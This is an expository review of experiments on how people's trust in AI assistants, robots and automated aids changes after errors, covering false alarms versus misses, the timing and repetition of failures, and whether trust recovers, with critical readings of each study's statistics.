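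A visible flaw in an AI's explanation can be useful if it warns people that the answer is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. But people relied less on the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

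People may still react mildly when someone points out the mistakes. In an earlier experiment by Rejón-Guardia and colleagues with 1,004 students, one group saw a flawed Barcelona plan and a note about its mistakes. The note said that the restaurant didn't exist, one sight was not where the plan implied and the suggested route was a bad idea. This group rated ChatGPT's accuracy at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 in the group without the note. The difference was larger in the smaller experiment described above, where the ratings were 3.3 and 4.9.

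People reacted strongly to made-up product information in an experiment on shopping assistants. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the experiment, which was led by Sayyed Khawar Abbas and published in August 2026 in the *Journal of Theoretical and Applied Electronic Commerce Research*. The 590 participants, from 15 European countries, read about an assistant that gave either an accurate product recommendation or one containing made-up information. On average, they rated how far the assistant had violated their expectations at 2.18 after accurate advice and 4.48 after advice with made-up information. Some participants also saw a notice about the system, but it did not significantly soften their reaction.

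In Abbas and colleagues' statistical model, people who felt more let down were more sceptical, checked more, thought the assistant less competent and adjusted their trust more. Those who adjusted their trust more had weaker intentions to keep using the assistant or buy the product. Once the model included this adjustment, the invented advice had no significant direct effect on intentions. That fits the idea that an error affects use by changing trust, but the survey measured all these reactions together, so it can't show which came first. The experiment compared wrong advice with right advice, so it also can't show whether an invented feature reduces trust more than an outdated price does. Real shoppers may not discover that a feature is invented until the product arrives, and some may never discover it.

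### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a warning about a problem that doesn't exist, and a miss is a failure to warn about a real one. Suppose a hospital ward uses a heart monitor for 1,000 hours, during which ten emergencies occur. On a sensitive setting, the monitor catches all ten but raises 90 false alarms, while on a strict setting it misses four emergencies but raises only four false alarms.

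| Setting | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance that a silent hour hides an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 10% | 0% |
| Strict | 60% | 0.4% |

With the sensitive setting, nine out of ten trips to the bedside are wasted. A nurse may start finishing other jobs before responding, but has no reason to check on patients whose monitors are quiet. With the strict setting, a nurse who once finds a patient in trouble when no alarm has sounded learns to make extra rounds, but still runs when one does. People therefore learn to ignore warnings after false alarms and to check for problems themselves after misses.

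Researchers distinguish compliance, which is responding to an alarm, from reliance, which is accepting silence as a sign that all is well. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the terms this way, following the psychologist Joachim Meyer. This meaning of reliance is narrower than Lee and See's. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measures compliance as the share of bags flagged by the aid that the screener rejects, and reliance as the share of bags cleared by the aid that the screener passes.

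Designers usually prefer false alarms to misses. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, they set thresholds very low so that the system misses few critical events, and as a result most alarms are false. Operators then respond more slowly and less often, which researchers call the cry wolf phenomenon. A nurse, for example, may be right that most alarms are false, but that doesn't justify ignoring them if each has a 10% chance of signalling a cardiac arrest and takes little effort to check.

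*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites three studies from 2005 to 2011 in which false alarms often harmed people's performance and trust more than misses did. In one of them, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system faults. Misses appeared to affect only how much the students relied on the aid when it was silent. False alarms affected both this reliance and how the students responded to alarms, so the two behaviours were not fully independent.

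Whether the students overreacted by trusting silence less after false alarms depends on what they knew about the aid. If the nurse knows that somebody has just turned up the monitor's sensitivity, more false alarms should mean fewer misses, and silence should be more reassuring. But most users don't know how the designers set the threshold or how good the sensor is. To them, a string of false alarms may suggest that the monitor can't distinguish a heart attack from a loose wire, which would make its silence less trustworthy too.

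False alarms don't always lower trust more than misses do. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found that the two had similar effects when people could easily see that the aid was wrong. *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that trust fell more when an alarm failed to sound than when one sounded. Within ten seconds of a false alarm, trust fell in 25% of cases and rose in 19%. Some drivers may have taken an unnecessary warning as a sign that the car was cautious. But trust also rises and falls without any alarm, so these percentages mean little unless we know how often it changed in ten-second periods without one.

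Differences in severity could explain why the results conflict. A missed hazard on the road can kill the driver, while a missed fault in a laboratory exercise loses the participant a few points. How easily users notice an error probably matters too. The nurse discovers every false alarm on reaching the bedside, but finds a miss only by checking on the patient or after the patient is harmed. Outside the laboratory, false alarms could lower trust more than misses simply because users see more of them.

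An AI can also make both errors at once. In a fault-detection experiment by Müller and colleagues (2024), cited in the train study, an AI sometimes missed the real fault and highlighted a fault-free area instead. This did more harm than the separate effects of a miss and a false alarm added together, possibly because the highlight draws people's attention away from where they might have found the fault themselves.

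### The same failure again

Predictable errors can be much easier to manage than unpredictable ones. Suppose an assistant processes 100 invoices and gets ten wrong. If all ten are among the 20 invoices in foreign currencies, a bookkeeper who knows this can check those 20 and catch every error. If the errors are scattered at random, checking 20 invoices will catch only two on average. The assistant is 90% accurate in both cases, but the bookkeeper has good reason to trust it more when its errors are predictable, because it is then more useful for getting the accounts right.

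Users also learn less about what else might be wrong from a repeated fault than from a new one. After one currency error, a second is unsurprising, but an error in a customer's address suggests a wider problem. But a second currency error is also evidence that the first wasn't a fluke. A user who had dismissed the first should then expect more errors on foreign invoices, so repetition doesn't always make an error less damaging.

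Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, compared repeated failures with varied ones. Fifty-four people each solved six picture puzzles with a robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it were holding the piece. It failed the same way all three times for 18 participants, while the other 36 saw each type of failure once.

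Average trust fell from 6.7 out of 7 after a perfect first puzzle to 5.7 after the first failure. It then rose slightly in the group that saw the same failure again and fell slightly in the group that saw a new one, but the groups did not differ significantly after either the second or the third failure. People rated the robot as significantly less intelligent when the second failure differed from the first, but this difference was gone by the third failure. The researchers conclude that mixed failures erode trust more, which is a stronger claim than their results support. With only 18 people in one group, they could also have missed a real effect.

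The experiment gave participants little chance to benefit from predictability. They could correct a misplaced piece afterwards, but they had to keep their hands off while the robot was moving and could not assign the difficult pieces to themselves. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite other work that is closer to the bookkeeper's situation. Logistics staff came to trust an imperfect AI planning system more as they learned to anticipate and adjust its suggestions. Professional dancers gradually came to trust an erratic robot as they learned its patterns. Neither example shows how trust would have changed if the same number of errors had been unpredictable.

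The robot in the puzzle experiment also responded to its failures in different ways. Sometimes it carried on in silence, sometimes it said that something might have gone wrong, and sometimes it named the problem and fixed the piece if necessary. After a failed grip or a misplaced piece, trust was higher when the robot acknowledged the failure than when it stayed silent. Naming and fixing the problem did not raise trust significantly more than a vague admission. After a freeze, the robot's response made no significant difference to trust.

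These results make sense if people use a robot's response to an error to judge whether it notices its mistakes. A robot that mimes placing a piece it never picked up shows that it can fail both to grip and to notice, so its partner now has to watch every move. A robot that admits the same failed grip gives its partner some reason to expect a warning next time. A freeze needs no correction, so people learn less from whether the robot noticed it. But every acknowledgement came with an apology, which may have raised trust by itself.

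Participants who saw all three failures ranked the freeze as less severe than the other two, and trust was lower after the more severe failures. Tabatabaei and colleagues also conclude that a severe failure reduces trust more after a mild failure than after another severe one, because the mild failure leaves people expecting better, but their test of that combination was not significant (p = 0.19). The severity of the previous failure did affect trust after the next one.

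## Early errors and late errors

Suppose Ana and Ben each check the same fourteen answers from an assistant, thirteen right and one wrong. Ana sees the wrong answer first and Ben sees it last. If the assistant never changes, they have the same evidence about it, and a rational learner in either position would finish with the same belief.

Ana and Ben may still end up disagreeing. Ana's bad first impression could affect how she judges the later answers, giving the earliest evidence extra weight, which psychologists call primacy. Ben could give the latest evidence extra weight because it is fresh in his memory, which they call recency. He might also suspect that the assistant has just got worse. And if a researcher asks about trust straight after the fourteenth answer, Ana has had thirteen good answers to help her get over her error, while Ben has had none since his.

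Ben's suspicion could be reasonable. The table shows how two users should react if both start with nine imagined successes and one imagined failure. One is sure the assistant never changes, while the other thinks it may and therefore reduces the old counts by a tenth before adding each new answer.

| User's view of the assistant | Fall after an early error | Fall after a late error | Final belief, error first | Final belief, error last |
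|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never changes | 8 points | 4 points | 92% | 92% |
| It may change | 9 points | 10 points | 95% | 88% |

A user who thinks the assistant may change should lose about the same amount of trust after an early error as after a late one, but should finish about seven points lower if the error came last. So lower final trust after a late error doesn't prove that people give recent events too much weight.

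### A rating at the end or a running total

Much of the disagreement about early and late errors comes from how researchers add up trust. Suppose an error costs a user *D* points, and the user regains *r* points between one rating and the next. If *k* more ratings follow the one straight after the error, then until trust has fully recovered

shortfall in the last rating = D − k × r

shortfall in the sum of ratings = D + (D − r) + (D − 2r) + … + (D − k × r)

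An early error leaves more ratings to come, so it makes the first shortfall smaller and the second one larger.

Collecting more ratings after a late error would fix the sum, because the sum would then include the whole recovery. The last rating still could not be used to compare the damage from early and late errors, since it would be back to normal after either one.

The two conflicting studies that Ebinger and colleagues compare both used robots. In the first, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people operated a robot that became less reliable at different points in a run. *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2012) describes the task as a slalom course with a second job to do at the same time, which kept people busy enough to need the robot's self-steering mode. Late failures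 looked worse in the questionnaire at the end of each run, and the researchers attributed this to recency.

The same group ran the second experiment in 2013. This time, a running total of changes in trust made early failures look worse than late ones. Ebinger and colleagues argue that the runs ended too soon after the late failures for the total to include the whole loss and recovery.

In the slalom, a recorded message told people about each wrong turn. When the robot's reliability dropped near the start of a run rather than later, people let more of these warnings pass before changing how much they let the robot steer, and they took longer to react to the latest one. Kaniarasu and colleagues conclude that people are slower to recognise an early drop, which doesn't suggest that early errors make an especially strong impression. Some people may have blamed themselves, since Desai and colleagues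 found that people's trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. But the evidence is thin, because only 39 of the 400 changes in steering mode came after a warning.

### Swerves near the start or end of a drive

Ebinger and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ratings from just before and just after a failure. Their 40 drivers each completed three drives of about 15 minutes on a simulated motorway. The car drove well in the first. The second added heavy rain and slight swerves, and drivers thought half their payment depended on how it went. In the third, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Half the drivers experienced this roughly two and four minutes into the drive, and the other half roughly ten and twelve minutes in.

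Trust fell by 30.9% after an early failure and 34.6% after a late one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.63). The researchers had expected the early failure to reduce trust more, because they thought people who had used a system for longer would find its failures easier to understand.

In the early-failure group, trust dropped after the first swerve, but it was already rising again ten seconds after the second one ended. It kept rising for two more ratings and had fully recovered by the end of the drive. The second swerve apparently did little to reduce trust, perhaps because drivers had already seen the car return to its lane. The late-failure group had less than three minutes left after its second swerve, compared with nearly eleven for the early group. A questionnaire at the end of the drive could therefore have made late failures look worse even if both groups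 had reacted in the same way.

These results don't rule out an effect of timing. Each group had only 20 drivers, and their reactions varied widely. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 12 percentage points more trust lost after early failures to about 19 points more lost after late failures. The experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 22 points or larger.

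Using percentages could also hide a difference. Ebinger and colleagues chose them because trust tends to build up during a drive, so it can fall further later on. But if trust stood at 5 out of 7 before the early failure and at 6 before the late one, the same percentages would mean falls of 1.5 and 2.1 points. The late failure would then have reduced trust noticeably more on the scale that drivers used.

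The early failure also wasn't really a first impression. Drivers had already spent half an hour with what may have felt like the same car, and it had swerved slightly in the rain. The researchers tried to stop drivers from treating it as the same car by telling them that each drive used a different version of the system. That may also have encouraged drivers to think of the system as something that changes. If so, similar falls in trust after early and late failures would be reasonable.

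### One wrong image in fourteen

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment much like Ana and Ben's. The researchers asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting teenagers from harmful content. Everyone saw an AI classify fourteen images, said whether they agreed with each classification, and then saw the right answer.

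Most participants saw one mistake, in which the AI flagged something harmless. It came on the first image, on the last or at a random point. For some people it was a severe mistake and for others a minor one, according to ratings from a separate group. The rest saw no mistakes. At the end, everyone answered a trust questionnaire, with these average scores out of 5:

| Severity group | Error first | Error last | Error at a random point | No error |
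|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

A minor error made almost no difference to trust wherever it came. A severe error lowered trust, and trust was lowest when the error came last. (The people in the two no-error groups had no mistake to judge as severe or minor, yet their averages differ by 0.14. This gives a rough idea of how far the scores can vary by chance.)

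Freel and colleagues report a highly significant effect of timing, but that test included the people who saw no error, so it partly reflects the well-known drop in trust after an AI makes a mistake. Among people who did see an error, the effect of timing was only just significant (p = 0.047). The evidence that timing matters more for severe errors fell short of significance (p = 0.08).

The clearest comparison is between people who saw a severe error first and people who saw one last, whose scores differ by 0.26 points. With about 45 people in each group, this difference is just short of significance by a rough calculation. The researchers also list five significant differences between individual groups, all involving military operators who saw a severe error last. Those operators trusted the AI less than operators who saw a minor error or none. The researchers don't list a significant difference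 between operators who saw a severe error last and those who saw one first.

The researchers conclude that late, severe errors are especially damaging in the military setting. Trust there was 0.85 points lower after a severe final error than after no error. In the social media setting it was 0.55 points lower, and the difference was not significant. But they found no evidence that the combined effect of timing and severity depended on the setting (p = 0.58).

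Because participants rated their trust only at the end, the experiment can't show whether a late error reduces trust more than an early one at the moment it happens. People who saw the error first then saw thirteen correct answers, which gave their trust time to recover, and some said it did. One wrote that the AI had gone "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool."

A final rating is still the right way to find out whether Ana and Ben end up with the same trust. Freel and colleagues' results suggest that they don't if the error is severe. If the AI never changes, a rational learner who saw the error first would end up with the same trust as one who saw it last, so recovery alone can't justify the gap. People who saw the error last may have given it too much weight, suspected that the AI was getting worse, or still been annoyed. A second questionnaire a day later would help separate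 these explanations, because annoyance should fade with time, but someone who suspects that the AI has got worse has no reason to change their mind until they see it work again.

Freel and colleagues worry that designers could exploit this effect by showing a system's correct results last. They suggest regulators could require systems to show outputs in chronological order with timestamps.

Early errors may do more harm outside the laboratory than this experiment suggests. Participants had to look at all fourteen images, but someone trying a new tool can give up after the first bad answer. A final rating from the remaining users would leave out those who quit because of an early error.

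### First impressions among experts

Some research finds that early errors damage trust more than late ones. In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2023) found that a robot's errors affected trust more when they came at the start of an interaction and had severe consequences. One of their studies followed people for three weeks, unusually long for this field, but had only six participants.

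*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested first impressions with a much less reliable system, which named the insects and spiders in 40 photographs and got 19 right. Some participants saw all the correct answers first, and the rest saw all the errors first. About half had studied entomology for at least a year at university, while the others knew little or nothing about it. The researchers analysed the results of 111 people, who rated their trust after every five photographs.

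The order of the photographs had no significant effect on the novices' trust, and they greatly overestimated the system's accuracy. They probably couldn't tell when it was wrong, so it made little difference when the errors appeared.

Order did affect the experts. Those who saw the correct answers first trusted the system more on average across the eight ratings. Their trust started high and fell as they encountered the errors. Experts who saw the errors first started with low trust, which rose only slightly.

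However, a perfectly rational learner would also show this difference in average trust, so it is not evidence of bias. Suppose someone starts with five imagined successes and five imagined failures, and judges every photograph correctly. Over the eight ratings, their estimate of the AI's accuracy would average 66% if the correct answers came first and 31% if the errors did, but it would finish at 48% either way.

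The experts' estimates of the system's overall accuracy, made after both groups had seen the same 40 answers, are stronger evidence. Those who had seen the correct answers first gave significantly higher estimates than those who had seen the errors first. If the most recent answers had influenced them more, the group that saw the errors first should have given the higher estimates. In a trust questionnaire at the same point, the effect of order across all participants fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

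The experts' comments also suggest that trust was hard to build after early errors. Of the 28 who saw the correct answers first, 21 said their trust had started high and then fallen. Only 8 of the 27 who saw the errors first said their trust had risen, and 5 said it had fallen, even though the system had improved. One noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because its earlier mistakes were "too scandalous".

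That reaction might be reasonable, since an entomologist may think that some mistakes show such poor knowledge of insects that a run of correct answers can't make up for them. But the other group saw the same mistakes and gave higher estimates of accuracy, so the mistakes alone can't explain the difference.

Several differences might explain why early errors did more lasting damage here and late ones did more in the experiment by Freel and colleagues. The experts who saw the errors first met 21 in a row, a far worse start than a single wrong image. The experts also had to decide for themselves whether each answer was right. One who already thought the system was hopeless might have been harsher on a doubtful identification, such as that of a butterfly that closely resembles another species. Freel and colleagues told people the right answer every time, so first impressions had less room to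 affect how people judged later answers. No experiment has yet varied these features separately to find out which of them matters.

### Reliability that rises or falls

An AI system can also improve or deteriorate gradually, so that its errors cluster early or late without a single memorable failure. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, showed people 300 pictures made of blue and orange squares and asked which colour was more common. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. People answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points, with 50 pictures at each step. For the other group, it fell from 100% to 50%.

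Both aids were right on 75% of the pictures overall, but by the end one was perfect and the other was no better than a coin toss. A user who could see the aid's record should have trusted the first much more. Counting every answer equally would have led a user to trust both aids the same, so it is a poor way to judge an aid whose accuracy changes.

People's trust ratings, however, which were collected every ten pictures, did not change significantly over time in either group or differ significantly between the groups. The ratings also showed no sign of hysteresis, in which trust at a given level of reliability depends on whether reliability has risen or fallen to that level. Holland and colleagues also describe an earlier version of the experiment, in which people saw the recommendation before giving their only answer. In that version, trust fell in both groups, even when the aid was improving.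 They suggest that answering first may change how people view the advice.

The flat ratings are weak evidence that people ignore changes in reliability, because nobody told participants which answers were right. They had to judge the aid from their own impressions of pictures that were almost evenly split. The researchers also excluded 59 of the 139 people they recruited because their first answers were too inaccurate, which left 40 in each group.

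People's use of the aid did change with its reliability. When the aid disagreed with their first answer, people whose aid was improving became more likely to switch to its answer, by about two percentage points per step, and people whose aid was getting worse became less likely to switch, by about three points per step. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Holland and colleagues take this as evidence that people can change how much they depend on an aid without changing how much they trust it.

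People could have produced this pattern without learning anything about the aid. Suppose someone's first answers are right 70% of the time. When they disagree with an aid that is right half the time, they will be right in 70% of those disagreements. When they disagree with a perfect aid, they will always be wrong. If people feel less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, they will switch more often with a more accurate aid, even if their opinion of it never changes. Researchers could test this by asking people how sure they are of each first answer and comparing only the disagreements in which they felt equally sure.

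## Recovery after errors and damage that lasts

An apology, an explanation or an upgrade may restore some of the trust lost after an error. Trust may also recover without any of these if the system keeps giving right answers. How much trust returns this way is hard to measure, because several things can leave trust low at the end of a study.

### Four patterns that look like lost trust

Suppose users rate an assistant at 80 out of 100, see it go wrong, and rate it at 65 a month later.

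| Pattern | Curve after the trouble starts | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow return | Still rising at the last rating | Trust gets back to 80 after more good answers |
| Incomplete return | Rises, then levels off below 80 | More good answers make no difference |
| Hysteresis | Lags behind as reliability falls and rises | At the same reliability, trust differs according to whether reliability rose or fell to that level |
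| User has left | Flat from the day they stopped | Trust rises once they see the system's answers again |

Under Bayes' rule, trust should often recover slowly. A user who starts out expecting the AI to be right 90% of the time needs nine correct answers to make up for one error, so a study that stops after five will find reduced trust even if every user follows the rule perfectly.

Researchers need a comparison group to tell whether trust has fully recovered after an error. Trust can drift during a session even when nothing goes wrong, so they should compare it with the trust of similar people who saw no error, which may no longer be 80.

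Ordinary learning can by itself produce hysteresis when a system's reliability changes. In the experiment by Holland and colleagues, an aid's reliability rose or fell in steps of ten points. At the end of the 70% stage, someone who knew which answers were right and counted them all equally would have estimated the improving aid's reliability at 60% and the declining aid's at 85%. Holding both aids at 70% for a long time would show whether the gap was temporary.

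Someone who stops using an assistant on the day it makes an error gets no more evidence about it, so their trust rating a month later may be much the same as it was that evening. This can be mistaken for incomplete recovery. If researchers survey only current users, that person drops out of the data and average trust seems to recover.

### Five confidently wrong answers

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) found damage to trust that outlasted dozens of good answers. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then saw the result. The questions were invented trivia and maths problems with a key fact missing, so participants could not look up the answers and had little besides the stated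 confidence to judge by.

That figure was normally a good guide. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Someone who accepted every answer above 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of them correctly. The 39 people in the control group, who saw only answers like these, did about that well. (The researchers call these answers calibrated, although an AI that is always right when it states 60% confidence is strictly underconfident.)

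Another 30 people saw ten of these answers, then five wrong ones given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more like the first ten. Their bets averaged about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group. The bets showed no sign of recovering, averaging 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents after it. Their judgement was less affected. After question 40, they judged 90% of the answers correctly, compared with 92% in the control group, but they still bet less.

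The flat bets suggest an incomplete recovery, but the session took an average of 6.7 minutes, and the 45 good answers must have taken about five of those. The experiment therefore can't show whether bets would have recovered by the next day. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect.

They also varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 |
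|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% |

One confidently wrong answer had no significant effect on bets. But only 27 people were in the group that saw just one, and the estimated drop was half a cent, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. The drop in bets levelled off at about five wrong answers, but people's judgement kept getting worse and their earnings kept falling as the number rose. From question 19 onwards, the control group won an average of 207 cents, compared with 158 for people who had seen five confidently wrong answers and 118 for those who had seen nine.

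Bets fell less among the 40 people who saw five right answers given with low confidence (10% to 40%) than among those who saw five confidently wrong answers. This may be because the low-confidence answers led people to doubt fewer of the later ones. In the ordinary phase, about 17% of answers had a confidence of 40% or less, while about 26% had a confidence of 70% or more. But the two groups earned similar amounts after the errors, with 4.2 cents per question in the low-confidence group and 4.0 in the confidently wrong group, compared with 5.2 in the control group.

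People bet on their own judgement of whether the AI's answer was right, so their bets don't measure trust in the AI. Someone convinced that the AI was always wrong could have bet the full 10 cents against it every time. A low bet shows that the person was unsure, perhaps because they doubted the confidence figure, and may also show caution about money. A correct judgement won as much as a wrong one lost, so anyone who cared only about average winnings should have bet 10 cents whenever they thought they were more likely right than wrong. Even the control group bet much less than that.

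Some doubt about the confidence figure was reasonable. By question 15, a typical participant in the five-error group had seen two or three right answers and about as many wrong ones with a confidence between 70% and 85%. By the end, they had seen about 14 right answers in that range and still only two or three wrong ones, so their doubt should have shrunk. Answers with a confidence between 55% and 70% were always right, so a user who tracked them separately never had a reason to bet less on them.

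### Why drivers recovered and bettors did not

In the driving simulator, Ebinger and colleagues found that trust returned within minutes of the car's last swerve. A driver can see a swerve begin and end, and every second of steady driving afterward is evidence that the fault has passed. Someone looking at an answer labeled with 82% confidence has no such evidence and learns only after betting whether the figure was misleading.

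The swerves showed drivers that the car could drive badly, but they could still watch the road and take over. The confidently wrong answers, by contrast, showed participants that they couldn't rely on the confidence figure they had used to tell good answers from bad, so they had reason to hesitate over later answers too.

Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers measured recovery. Drivers only rated their trust, while bettors risked money after losing some. The researchers also compared drivers' trust with its level earlier in the same drive, but compared bettors with a group who saw no confidently wrong answers. Trust in the car tended to grow with use, so drivers who never saw a swerve might have finished with more trust than those who recovered. By the stricter standard used for bettors, the drivers' recovery might have been incomplete too.

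The drivers had also just finished a simulated drive in heavy rain, in which trust averaged 3.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 on the sunny drive before it. If the rain left their trust lower at the start of the next drive, they had less to regain. A comparison group of drivers who saw no swerves on that last drive would solve both problems.

### Reliability that falls and comes back

Dhuliawala and colleagues interrupted a good system with five bad answers. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a much longer period of unreliable advice. In their study, 131 people classified pictures or geometric shapes with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was set to be right 90% of the time for the first 72 trials, then 75%, 60% and 45% for 24 trials each, and then 90% again for the last 72.

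Participants' scores for telling the categories apart fell from 2.0 to about 1.3 in the bad period, then returned to 2.0. This recovery is little evidence about trust, because people who follow advice just as often as before will score higher once the advice improves. Participants' trust ratings did not change detectably between the end of the bad period and the end of the experiment.

The paper's abstract reports that trust rose after the advice got worse, but its results section reports that trust fell. If the results section is right, trust then failed to recover over 72 trials of good advice; otherwise, there was no loss to recover from. The paper mentions feedback only for practice trials, so participants may not have been able to tell that the advice had improved.

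The earlier version of the coloured-squares experiment, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, also provides uncertain evidence of hysteresis. Trust fell whether the aid's reliability rose to 100% or fell from it. If both groups started with similar trust, people who reached a perfect aid after seeing worse ones trusted it less than people who began with a perfect aid, which would be hysteresis. But ratings might also have fallen because people grew tired of judging hundreds of nearly identical pictures.

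### First failures and later ones

A system's first failure often reduces trust more than its next one. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes a drive in which an automated car performed poorly at the sixth and tenth intersections. Trust dropped much further at the sixth than at the tenth, and recovered gradually in between. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a similar result that Nesset and colleagues found with robots.

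Some of this follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a user's initial trust is equivalent to having seen the AI succeed nine times and fail once. After a first error, the user should lower their estimate of the AI's accuracy by 8 percentage points. If three good answers follow, a second error should lower it by only 6, because the user now has more evidence and expects less of the AI. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* lists this kind of stabilization as one of three known properties of trust, and attributes it to growing familiarity and firmer expectations.

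People may also learn from the first failure that the system can fail at all. Suppose a user thinks an automated car is equally likely to be perfect or to handle only 80% of intersections well. They would then put the chance that it handles the next one well at 90%. A single failure rules out the perfect car, so their estimate drops to 80%, and no later failure or success changes it. The user's trust falls only at the first failure and never fully recovers, even though their reasoning is correct.

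One bad answer doesn't always turn people against an algorithm. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller studied successive forecasts by 87 people who received bad advice from an otherwise good algorithm. They could not confirm any aversion to the algorithm immediately afterwards, and their estimates suggested that people came to favour it more over time. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest initial aversion.

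### Users who never find out

Trust can recover through good performance only if the user sees that performance. Suppose someone relies on an assistant only while they think it has more than a 70% chance of being right. They start at 80%, as if they had already seen four right answers and one wrong one. The assistant is actually right 90% of the time, but its first answer is wrong. The user's estimate falls to 4/6, or 67%, so they stop using the assistant and see no more answers that could correct their estimate.

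If the first answer had been right and the second wrong, the user's belief would have been 5/7, or 71%, and they would have kept using the assistant. About 16% of users with these starting beliefs would eventually abandon it, most of them after the first answer. The rest would keep using it and learn that it is right about 90% of the time. In a survey of all users, including those who had left, the average belief would eventually be about 86%. Every user followed Bayes' rule, so this lasting shortfall in trust does not come from a bias against errors.

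The opposite mistake, thinking too highly of a poor assistant, tends to correct itself because the person keeps using it and sees it fail. Learning theorists call this imbalance the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used it to explain why people and organisations can seem averse to risk and change even if they have no inherent aversion to either.

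The same selective feedback could explain some algorithm aversion. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes a study in which the problem was that people who override a machine's recommendation don't always see whether it was right. If they keep refusing to use the machine, it may be because they lack evidence about its accuracy rather than because they hold past errors against it.

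Stopping at 67% makes sense for a user with one task left. A user with hundreds of tasks ahead might do better to try the assistant a few more times on tasks where an error would do no harm, because learning that it is right 90% of the time would help with all the later tasks.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory of this bias to people who use an option less, but don't stop completely, when they think it is worse. For example, a user who cuts back from ten questions a day to one would need nine days, rather than one, to see the nine right answers that make up for an error. In a week-long study, this slow recovery would look incomplete.

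Most experiments don't let participants stop using the system, so they may overstate how much trust recovers in ordinary use. In the betting experiment, everyone saw all 60 answers and their results, even people who might have closed a real app after the fifth wrong answer. Researchers could test this by letting participants stop, then showing some of the system's later answers to a random half of those who did. If trust recovered only in that half, the others' trust stayed low because they hadn't seen those answers.

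### Weeks and years of use

Longer studies are closer to ordinary use, but they are rare, and researchers usually have less control over what participants see. In *Missing Pieces* (2024), 51 gig drivers spent seven days within a two-week period using an AI tool that recommended work schedules. The more accurate they thought the tool was, the more they trusted it. This is consistent with drivers learning from the tool's performance, but those who trusted it more may also have judged the same schedules more favorably.

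*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, Kahr's 2025 doctoral thesis, includes an experiment in which people planned deliveries with an AI whose performance changed over four sessions in two weeks. Across the thesis, familiarity with an AI made people more tolerant of its errors, and trust could recover. Early experiences sometimes led people to rely on the AI too much or too little for a while.

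Kahr warns that recovery of trust may not always be appropriate. Someone who has seen hundreds of answers should react less to one more error, but should not become more confident in a system that keeps failing as often as before. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which trust in a small humanoid robot rose over several sessions although its error rate stayed the same. Participants may have started with too little trust, or they may have grown fond of the robot.

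For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and colleagues interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. The experts had come to trust the system even though they could clearly point out its flaws. Inconsistent behaviour disrupted that trust, as did frequent attempts to improve the system, which made it harder to understand and control. Even an upgrade that reduces errors can make users' knowledge of a system's weaknesses outdated.

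These interviews can't show how quickly trust returned after any particular error, because people were looking back over years. They also leave out anyone who had stopped working with the system, so they may make recovery look better than it was. Even when the experts trusted the system, they sometimes overrode decisions they knew to be correct to protect their colleagues' well-being, so counting rejected recommendations would have overstated their distrust.

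## Trust when users cannot see whether the answer was right

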